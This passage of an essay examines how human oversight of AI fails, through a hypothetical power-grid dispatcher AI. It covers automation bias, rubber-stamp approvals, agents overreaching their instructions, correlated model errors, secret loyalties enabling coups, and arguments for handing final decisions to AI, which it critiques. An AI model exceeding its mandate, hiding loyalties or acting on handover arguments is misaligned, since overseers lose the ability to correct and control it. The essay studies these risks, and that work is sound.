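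Training does not seem to remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

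The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but not whether the physicians would have done better alone. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show how many of its mistakes they caught.

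Errors are harder to catch when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed its checks, and in some it passed them despite being defective. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some of those who missed a defect had run only generic checks, and others had found evidence of it and misread it. Grid operators have some advantage, since an overloaded line usually sets off an alarm, but an unsafe switching plan can leave every meter reading normal until the next storm.

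Better displays can speed up review without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

A more specific signal worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. One group saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A control room could use a similar signal to direct an operator's attention, provided the models behind it did not tend to make the same errors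 as the dispatcher AI.

In both programming and question-answering, people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they were checking. A power company therefore learns little by asking its operators whether they feel in control. It would learn more by planting errors and seeing whether operators catch them, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for staff who supervise bank agents.

### Lost skill and repeated requests

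An operator who supervises a reliable machine gets less practice at the work it does. According to Dissanayake and colleagues' summary of "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, automating routine work can turn people into supervisors while reducing the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. A dispatcher AI would probably need help when the grid was hardest to manage, from an operator who had not planned a switching sequence herself for months.

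Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One, a graduate student, felt that AI made work faster but that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Another checked the system's work carefully at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Checking less is a fairly sensible response to a reliable tool, because most checks find nothing, but it gradually weakens the human safeguard against the tool's rare failures.

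A company might respond by asking for more approvals, but each request takes time and attention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, oversaw the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action, while others left the decisions to a reviewing model. The rest wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

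The standing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But the people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions, 20.1 percentage points below the people who decided on each action and 14.5 points below the reviewing model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a person approved them.

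In Yan's results, the people who answered the most requests blocked more overreach than the people who wrote rules, which complicates the usual complaint that people face too many requests. But eighteen requests in a day is few, and a power grid could produce thousands.

### Two thousand proposals in one shift

Suppose a dispatcher AI proposes 2,000 switching actions during an operator's eight-hour shift, and none takes effect without her approval. Eight hours contain 28,800 seconds, so if she takes no breaks she has

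28,800 ÷ 2,000 = 14.4 seconds

for each action. In that time she can read a line of text and press a button. She cannot also check the condition of the line, find out whether a crew is working on it and see what would happen if a neighbouring line failed.

If a proper check takes five minutes, she can complete 96 in a shift, which is just under 5 per cent of the proposals. The company would need 21 operators to check them all. With only one, more than 95 per cent of decisions take effect without substantive review, a share Shu and Wei call φ, and the AI in effect makes those decisions. The company could still truthfully report that a person had approved every action.

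Unsafe proposals may also be rare. If one in 100 is unsafe, the operator sees one about every 24 minutes. When she misses one and a substation burns, the log will contain her approval and its time. She is then a moral crumple zone, because she will have to answer for a failure she had 14.4 seconds to prevent.

If the AI acts without waiting for approval, it can keep acting while the operator responds. Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the time people take to interpret an alert and get a decision approved. Suppose an alarm appears after 20 seconds, the operator opens it 30 seconds later, and she takes two minutes to understand it. Calling her supervisor takes another minute, and stopping the AI takes 10 seconds. In those four minutes, an AI that switches something every 10 seconds takes 24 more actions.

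### Control at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in its online journal *War Room* that human control of such systems becomes an illusion. They criticise a popular belief that people working with machines will outperform either alone, because each has abilities the other lacks. They are willing to grant that people have special abilities. But the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions in which someone makes it, and they expect high-intensity warfare to provide terrible ones:

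1. Large numbers of sensors and autonomous weapons create a demand for fast, complex decisions.
2. People cannot decide that fast and cannot slow the clock, so a queue forms. Each delay makes the decisions behind it more out of date.
3. People clear the queue by improvising, in ways that hand control to the machine or damage the system.

Hill and Gerras describe three ways people are likely to improvise under this pressure. First, people may bundle many small decisions into a single approval. The grid operator could group her 2,000 proposals into 40 packages and spend 12 minutes on each. This sounds more responsible, but each package would contain 50 actions, so she would still have only 14.4 seconds per action. Second, people may defer to the machine. Hill and Gerras quote an officer who used Lavender, an AI system with which Israel has reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. He spent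 about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Third, people may change the system's settings without permission, for example by letting it handle more decisions on its own. All three relieve the pressure for a while and can hide the problem from superiors, who still believe that a person is deciding.

Hill and Gerras's argument is persuasive where people would have to approve individual actions at machine speed. It is less persuasive where people can set a slower pace. An enemy may set the pace of a battle, but a power company can plan much of its maintenance switching days ahead. The argument also covers only people at the point of action. Engineers who set a system's limits beforehand, or a regulator who can remove the system afterwards, may still have real control. Hill and Gerras treat speed as a reason to let machines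 decide without people, but it is equally a reason for people to exercise their control before or after the machine acts.

### Judgement at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes this second view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks last-minute human overrides are least reliable when people most want them, because the operator is rushed, stressed and short of information. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see a white van can wrongly attack a harmless one or wrongly spare a dangerous one, and any rule that reduces one error increases the other. Santoro argues that balancing these errors is a question of doctrine and law that people should settle before the system goes into use. Engineers make a similar choice in advance when they set a relay's threshold, since a relay that is too sensitive cuts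 off healthy lines and one that is not sensitive enough lets faulty lines burn.

Designers can make these choices only for situations they foresee. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that companies build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance. It concludes that people must also judge an agent's work while the agent is running. Santoro answers a similar objection about combat by arguing that if a situation is too unusual for a model trained on extensive data, there is little reason to expect one exhausted person to do better.

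That is a fair answer when the person sees only what the AI sees, and Santoro limits his claim to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". But a control room operator may have a repair crew on the telephone who can see that the line is lying in a field. Her veto then corrects an error that the AI, however capable, could not have found in its own data. This suggests that companies should give operators separate instruments and people to call, because a clearer summary from the same model would rely on the same information, including any errors in it.

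Santoro would keep operators and have them use software to watch for signs of general failure, such as a gradual drift in the system's decisions. This is more realistic than 2,000 separate approvals. But it is also the kind of supervisory work that Bainbridge worried about, and an operator who notices a drift still needs the skill and the power to act on it.

### Inaction, irreversible actions and practice

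In another article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. He proposes a mechanism that holds each high-stakes action for a limited time and cancels it if no approval arrives. The mechanism would sit outside the model, so that nobody could get round it by deceiving the model.

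When the operator can properly check only 96 of 2,000 proposals, the default determines what happens to the other 1,904. They all take effect if the AI goes ahead unless she objects, and none do if it waits for her approval and she approves only what she has checked. Inaction is the safer default when waiting does little harm, as with routine maintenance, but it is dangerous in a shortage, when failing to disconnect some customers can bring down the whole grid. Engineers therefore have to choose a default for each kind of action and authorise urgent actions in advance within fixed limits. A default of inaction also creates a queue, and a manager who sees 1,904 stalled actions may press the operator to approve them faster.

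Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would shorten the queue. If 100 of the 2,000 proposals are hard to reverse and the AI may carry out the others within set limits, the operator has 288 seconds for each, nearly the five minutes she needs. Oktenli makes a similar proposal for the military, in which a system may gather more sensor data on its own but a person must authorise a strike that risks irreversible harm.

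People would first have to agree on which actions are irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's ratings of software tools show how much people's judgments can differ. Oktenli also points out that harmless steps can add up to serious harm. For example, an AI might move load off one line, release a second for maintenance and send a spare generator's output to a neighbouring region. Operators could reverse each step within the hour, but together the steps leave a town dependent on a single line as a storm approaches. The approval rule therefore has to cover the condition of the grid as well as individual actions. A company could require a person's consent to any step that would leave a town with only one source of supply, even if operators could easily reverse it.

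All these arrangements still need operators who could do the work themselves, and regular manual drills are meant to maintain that ability. One day a month without the AI would give a company's staff 36 eight-hour shifts of practice a year, or about seven for each of five crews. That may be enough to keep routine switching familiar, but a drill in mild weather does not prepare anyone for an ice storm, which crews can practice for in a simulator.

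If the AI is the better dispatcher, drills make the grid less safe on the days when people run it. The company can reduce this risk by choosing days of low demand and keeping the AI ready to resume control.

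## Concentration of decisions, shared models and human power

A company whose staff can still run the grid by hand has some protection if its AI fails. It can also ask neighbouring companies for electricity and repair crews. But if those neighbours bought the same AI, theirs may fail on the same day for the same reason.

People call this concentration, but they also use the word for two other situations. In one, a single system makes many kinds of decisions, as when a dispatcher AI also plans maintenance and drafts the emergency plan. In the other, a few people or governments control the AI that everyone else depends on. These situations can occur separately. If ten utilities each ran a copy of one freely downloadable model on their own computers, they would share its flaws, but its developer could not switch it off. If they rented ten different models from one company, the flaws might differ,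 but that company could withdraw all ten.

When one system makes many kinds of decision, a single mistake can affect all of them without being caught. Suppose a network map wrongly shows two lines into a village that has only one. A planner using that map might take the real line out of service for repair, but a dispatcher with her own map would object. If one AI does both jobs from the same map, nothing prompts an objection, and its emergency plan will also rely on the nonexistent line. An attacker also needs to break into only one system. Shu and Wei's measure of control partly reflects these risks, since it rises with the number and reach of a system's decisions. However, a single system can coordinate actions that might conflict if separate systems took them.

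### Ten utilities and one fault

Suppose ten utilities each use an AI with a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious error. If their faults are independent, the chance that at least one utility fails in a given year is

1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096

or 9.6 per cent, and all ten almost never fail together. Now suppose all ten use one model, and every serious error comes from a flaw they share. Nothing happens in 99 per cent of years, and in the other 1 per cent all ten fail. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, at 0.1 a year.

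| | Independent faults | A tenth of faults shared by all | One wholly shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one utility fails | 9.6% of years | 8.7% of years | 1% of years |
| Three or more fail | About 1 year in 8,800 | About 1 year in 920 | 1 year in 100 |
| All ten fail | Almost never | About 1 year in 1,000 | 1 year in 100 |
| Average failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Over ten years, the utilities with the shared model have a 90 per cent chance of no serious error, compared with 37 per cent for those with independent faults. A regulator who judged by past records could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the shared model is safer, because its record would probably be clean until it failed at every utility at once.

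Ten failures at once are usually worse than ten failures in different years, because a utility that fails alone can get power and crews from the others. If all ten fail together, each has to restart without help, and hospitals may run out of generator fuel while they wait. A region that can cope with two failures at a time would be overwhelmed about once in 8,800 years if the faults were independent, and once in 100 years if they were wholly shared.

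It might even be worth accepting worse models if they fail independently. Suppose each of the ten utilities could run its own independent model, but with a 2 per cent yearly chance of failure instead of the shared model's 1 per cent. If a blackout of all ten does K times as much damage as a blackout of one, the average yearly damage, measured in single-utility blackouts, is 0.01K with the shared model and about 0.2 with separate ones. Separate models are then better when K is above 20, meaning that a joint blackout is more than twice as bad as ten single ones.

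A utility choosing for itself would consider the doubled risk from using a separate model but not most of the benefit, which goes to other companies' customers. The likely result is that utilities share the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, after farmland planted with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

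Another advantage of the shared model is that once somebody finds the flaw, the developer can repair it for all ten utilities at once, although a bad update would reach them just as quickly.

Utilities that use different models may still share a fault elsewhere. Thapa and colleagues count training data, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels as parts of an AI system's supply chain, and otherwise independent companies may share any of these. A failure could then spread between companies along routes that a map of power lines and pipelines would not show.

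### How alike the models' mistakes are

Even models from rival developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size. Ten utilities that each choose the most accurate model they can find may therefore end up with similar errors, even if they all buy different products.

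Those models are now old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, which make 703 possible pairs. They first estimated how differently each pair produces text, by checking how much space a compression program saved when it stored the two models' answers together. Texts with common patterns compress well together. They then looked for shared mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions, using a score that corrects for chance:

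score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here is the number of cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all cases in which at least one was wrong. The level expected by chance allows for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, and a score of 0 means the models agreed no more than that. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, so the most different pairs still shared errors more often than chance would produce, but by about half as much. The score barely varied with how similar the answers were in meaning, from 0.141 for the closest pairs to 0.139 for the most distant. A utility that found two models' answers quite different in meaning would therefore learn little about whether the models would fail together.

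Forecasting gives a starker picture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research put the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, although on different questions. A standard formula shows what such a correlation costs. If N forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation ρ (rho), averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

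effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Copies of one model do even worse. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market in which ten agents running on the same model bet against one another on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market was no more accurate than a single agent.

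Voting does not reliably correct errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. A panel of dispatcher AIs could likewise outvote the one that had noticed the danger.

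The measured excess in this agreement can change drastically with the baseline used for comparison and with the choice of models and questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are hard, so models will miss them together even if they have nothing else in common. This is a fair criticism of claims that models agree "too much", but it matters less to a region with ten utilities. If all ten AIs fail in an ice storm, the lights go out whether the cause was shared training data or a hard problem. The cause does affect the remedy, because another model might help against a shared flaw in training, but a problem that is hard for every model requires a different kind of protection.

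All these figures come from exam questions and forecasts, so they do not measure how often two dispatcher AIs would choose the same unsafe switching plan. Utilities could find out by running candidate systems through the same simulated emergencies and comparing their failures. This would be a better guide to whether the systems fail together than knowing who supplied them.

### RAND's simulated grid

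RAND, an American research organisation, has described simulations in which a power grid's performance slipped as more of its operators used AI. RAND's popular account attributes this to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The underlying working paper instead supports the explanation that the operators without AI had been steadying the grid.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing mathematical model of a grid. Some operators generate power, and others, called load aggregators, supply it to consumers. Each tries to increase its own payoff, and all of them lose when supply and demand do not match. At each step the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its output or load, unless a network fault has cut it off.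 The operator chooses action a with probability

exp(T × payoff of a) ÷ the sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

where T controls how strongly it favours the best option. Good actions are likely, but bad ones keep a small chance.

Tapia and colleagues tested four meanings of "using AI", one at a time: operators could choose from a wider range of actions, act more often, lose contact less often, or pick the best option more consistently. They gave the capability to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators on each side of the market, or to six on one side only. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

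Only the wider range of actions available to operators with AI caused trouble. They could consider any action, while operators without AI could consider only actions close to what they were already doing. With one AI user on each side, total welfare rose slowly to about −15,000 in the model's own units, close to its apparent maximum near 0. With many AI users, it rose faster, but more runs then fell towards a far worse stable state at about −4.5 million. The paper is inconsistent about whether three or six AI users on each side gave the best results, so the point beyond which more AI users make results worse is uncertain.

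The cause was the size of the mistakes. An operator with a wide choice of actions could, in rare cases, make a very large mistake. The next operator might be unable to compensate, because it was on the wrong side of the market or had too little room to adjust, or it might make another mistake. Operators without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct.

In the original model, every operator had the full range of actions, and when Tapia and colleagues reran it without any AI, many runs fell into the same bad state. The result is therefore more about unrestricted choice than about AI. They also could not fully reproduce the original results, and their model leaves out overloaded lines and spreading blackouts. The work is weak evidence about what real grids will do, but it clearly shows how individually capable operators can end up worse off as a group.

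### What diversification can fix

People who advise utilities to diversify usually mean buying from several suppliers. The evidence on shared errors suggests that this gives less independence than the number of suppliers implies. Even in the simulations, where the AI users did not share a model and each made its own random mistakes, the grid deteriorated because one operator's large mistake affected everyone. The same could happen to ten utilities with ten unrelated AIs.

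Limiting how far any AI may change output or load in one step would address this whichever models the utilities used. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to small steps but kept their other advantages, the runs settled at about −970,000. That is much better than the bad state but well short of the best, so the limit has a drawback. Tapia and colleagues also suggest that a central authority able to make several operators act together might rescue a failing grid. This would reduce one danger by giving one body many more decisions, so that body would need its own protection against error.

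Varying the kind of safeguard probably protects against shared faults better than varying the brand of model. Older dispatch software, a relay with its own sensor, and an operator on the telephone with a repair crew are unlikely to make the same mistake as a language model. Utilities can also install updates on different days, so that a faulty one does damage at one company before the others install it. However, an urgent security fix would then take longer to reach the last company.

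### Models that a foreign government can withdraw

Ten utilities can also lose a shared model even when it works properly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specific details of the security concern, and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that night that Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?*, and customers using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July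 with tighter restrictions.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A utility using one of those would have noticed no change, while one that depended on Fable 5 would have had a few hours at most to find a substitute. A government can revoke a model like this, but the affected households may have had no part in electing that government.

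Few countries can avoid this dependence by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models. Developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong incentive to keep foreign customers connected, but the June order overrode that incentive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis. That possibility led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

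Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries run open-weight models on domestic computers. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions to compete in training new models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so no foreign government can switch off a copy that is already running. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies because the states that produce open models may restrict them too.

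The fallback may be less capable. In a British and American government test in July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. But a grid's fallback only has to be good enough to keep the power on, and many routine tasks do not need the best model. A harder problem is that countries have few strong open models to choose from. If they all keep the same one, they will be protected against a foreign government but will again be exposed to a shared fault.

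### Obedient AI and coups

Control of very capable AI could also give a few people power over their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who wants to seize a state has so far needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and the engineers who keep the lights on. These people can refuse, and a coup may fail if enough of them do. AI that could do their jobs would make their consent unnecessary. Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers:

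- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- A developer or an insider could build in a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at the skills a coup requires, such as hacking, weapons design and strategy.

Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the grid company to cut power to cities where protesters are gathering. Today the order would have to pass through managers, dispatchers and field crews, and some of them might stall or leak it to the press. A dispatcher AI that reliably did what its official controllers wanted could cut the power within seconds.

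A serious objection to keeping AI under human authority is that the more reliably AI obeys people, the more power it gives to whoever issues the orders. Making AI obedient may therefore remove an old safeguard against disloyal presidents, which is that their subordinates can refuse to carry out orders.

One answer is to make AI serve institutions and laws instead of individuals. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several parties to have access to the most dangerous capabilities, so that no small group has sole access.

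People often disagree about what is lawful during a constitutional crisis, so an AI that refuses a government's order based on its own reading of the constitution has some authority of its own. But refusing is a much smaller power than commanding. If the AI will not disconnect a city, the president can still send people to open the breakers by hand, and those people can refuse too. Refusal can also be dangerous in a real electricity shortage, so the AI would need to tell an emergency from a pretext. A president who controlled the model's training could also replace it with a more obedient one. Refusal is therefore a safeguard only if no single person can change the model, which is partly a question of who should be able to shut such systems down.

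The argument holds only if AI can replace most of the people a coup now needs and rivals have nothing comparable. Power grids, for example, still need field crews. Nobody can test the prediction in an experiment, so its probability is a matter of judgement. Some precautions would be easy to adopt, though. Requiring two officials from separate institutions to approve any order to disconnect a city would also catch honest mistakes. "Human authority" over infrastructure therefore has to mean the authority of institutions with internal checks, since one person with an obedient AI could do as much damage as an AI that nobody controlled.

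### Losing influence without a coup

Most people could also lose their influence without anyone seizing it. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, a state can collect its revenue from a few AI companies and has less reason to worry about what everyone else wants. Those companies can then use their wealth to influence the laws, which may speed up the change. This could happen even if each step looks sensible and no AI is hostile or disobedient.

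Critics can reply that people would keep their votes and property, and could pass protective laws while they still have influence. Governments also look after children and pensioners, who do little of the work, although working relatives and voters often insist on it. The argument these critics dispute seems strongest where a group's influence comes mainly from its ability to stop work. Power station staff can threaten to strike, for good causes or bad ones, and a government has to take the threat seriously. Regular manual drills would maintain their skills but preserve little of this leverage, because a strike puts pressure on a government only while the grid depends on the strikers.

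## The case for handing final decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues describe humans losing influence without anyone choosing it. Others think societies should deliberately give final decisions to AI because ordinary people would be better off. The fullest defence is Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He separates two ideas that critics often merge. "Successionism", which he rejects, holds that AI should take over even at humanity's expense. "Handoverism" holds that human interests come first, but that well-aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best.

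Supporters of handing final decisions to AI make four arguments, based on better decisions, bad human rulers, competition, and the difficulty of controlling systems far more capable than people.

### Better and faster decisions

1. Governments and power companies exist to serve people, so what matters is how well they do it.
2. A sufficiently capable and well-aligned AI would serve people better than officials do.
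3. Requiring human approval makes the AI's decisions slower and often worse.
4. Therefore AI should make the final decisions.

Alexander calls the state a service provider that supplies coordination, public order and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, towns would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He imagines an American election in which a perfectly aligned "Claude 10" runs against four human politicians. It cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults wiser people, and holds views closer to the voter's than any rival's are. A voter who still prefers a human must either doubt this description or knowingly choose a worse president.

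Requiring human approval can also do harm. Suppose a dispatcher AI makes 10,000 major decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The operators who review them catch 30 of the errors but also overrule 0.5 per cent of the 9,900 sound decisions, or about 50, so their veto adds about 20 mistakes overall. If every mistake does equal damage, a veto with these rates helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 1.6 per cent of the time.

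One reply is that AI should not choose a society's goals. Palfrey (2026), in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, writes that AI cannot decide which outcomes are worth pursuing. This is doubtful as a claim about ability, since a language model can rank policies and give its reasons. It is stronger as a claim about who has the right to decide, because better judgement does not by itself give anyone that right. But someone who accepts that governments exist only to provide services will weigh this principle against the blackouts that AI control could prevent.

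A more practical reply is that delegated authority would provide nearly all the same benefits. The arithmetic about vetoes is a reason not to review every decision, but it doesn't rule out letting a regulator replace the AI. That power has little downside while the AI works well, and it becomes valuable when the AI stops doing so. Even Claude 10 would not have final authority if it had to win re-election after four years.

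The claims that AI decides better and that human approval makes its decisions worse can be tested. A power company could have an AI record what it would do while people ran the grid, then replay both sets of decisions in a simulator. The company could also check how often operators were right to overrule the AI. But no experiment can show that service is all that matters in a government.

### Human rulers may be worse

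The danger that obedient AI would make coups easier also supports an argument for handover:

1. Would-be tyrants fail because they need workers and soldiers to cooperate.
2. AI will replace most workers and soldiers.
3. Whoever commands AI soldiers could then seize power permanently.
4. AI soldiers that were loyal to democracy itself would refuse to help.
5. Therefore the final control of force should rest with such AI.

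Alexander considers dividing the command among people instead. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve orders, they could still conspire to rule together. A conspiracy would be much harder if 51 per cent of voters had to approve each order with private digital keys, but he doubts that anyone will build such a system. Defenders of democracy have to stop every attempt at dictatorship, since a single success is enough. Alexander also thinks that if American politics keeps deteriorating at its recent rate for fifty years, the result will probably be dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation.

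He points out that societies already depend on soldiers who believe in democracy, and says that depending on AI soldiers would differ mainly in being more final. That difference is large, because human soldiers retire, talk to their families and disagree with one another, so many people must separately decide to obey an illegal order. Copies of one model would all interpret the constitution the same way, and if that interpretation were wrong, no unit would resist.

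Whoever trains the AI soldiers could also give them a secret loyalty. Several institutions could supervise the training together, but they might conspire, just as the president, the Speaker and the Joint Chiefs might. If divided control is safe enough for training, it may also be safe enough for command. Alexander could answer that conspirators would have fewer opportunities during training than during decades of command. That is true if the model never changes, but each update would give them another chance.

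At most, the argument supports giving an AI the power to refuse. An AI can refuse to fire on protesters without having the authority to decide which district loses electricity in January.

Testers could give AI models many simulated orders, some lawful and some not, and see whether the models' refusals depended on an order's legality or its wording. The models could improve on people without being perfect, since human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders. It is harder to test whether AI will replace most soldiers and workers.

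Some proposals called handovers would leave final authority with people. In one of Alexander's, each citizen trains an AI on her political views, and it negotiates and votes for her, but she can overrule it. In his most extreme proposal, quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit", with no guarantee that anyone could take that power back.

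### Pressure from competitors

Handover could also happen because nobody can afford to refuse it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his personal views, the company's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to take their hands off the wheel. Ball describes this future in order to oppose it, but others could use the same reasoning to defend a handover:

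1. Organisations that let AI decide without waiting for people outperform those that don't.
2. Organisations that fall behind must copy the leaders or disappear.
3. Nobody can make every competitor keep people in charge.
4. Therefore final decisions will pass to AI, and a society that resists will lose to one that does not.

Even if the prediction is correct, it gives no reason to welcome the result. The pressure also varies greatly between industries. Trading firms and armies have rivals that can exploit a delay within seconds, but if a grid operator takes five minutes to check a switching plan, households cannot move to another regional grid.

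Competition also affects some kinds of human control more than others. Having people approve every action slows a company all day, whereas a board's power to dismiss the AI barely slows it until the board uses that power. But keeping that power usable is expensive, because the company must still be able to run without the AI. A company that runs its grid by hand one day a month gives up the AI's advantages on about 3 per cent of days, and it has to pay trained staff all year. Managers under competitive pressure might well cut this spending first, and the damage would stay hidden until the AI failed. Requiring every company to maintain the same fallback would remove the competitive advantage of cutting it.

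Recent decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI show that a leading company can slow down by itself for a few weeks, but not that it could do so for years while its rivals continued. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position, and it called for common standards so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage.

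Researchers could test the claim about performance by comparing companies that require human approval with similar ones that do not. They would need to follow the companies for a long time, because a five-year study would miss a serious failure in the tenth year, such as a fire that destroys a substation, and would count the company as a success based on its earlier savings.

### Control that cannot last

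The remaining argument concerns systems far more capable than the people supervising them:

1. Developers will build such systems.
2. People cannot keep control of them indefinitely.
3. A planned transfer to AI that people have checked is safer than losing control to AI that they have not.
4. Therefore people should prepare to hand over final decisions while they can still choose who receives them.

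An unnamed employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists. He did not want this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

People may also lose control in practice while formally keeping it. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an online post, calls this "decision handoff". One of its examples is a programmer who gives an AI a general goal and then accepts every suggestion that isn't obviously insane. In another, from a fictional scenario, superintelligent systems must obey a human committee but make nearly all the important decisions. A reader of the post adds the example of a president who makes every decision himself but relies entirely on an AI's briefings.

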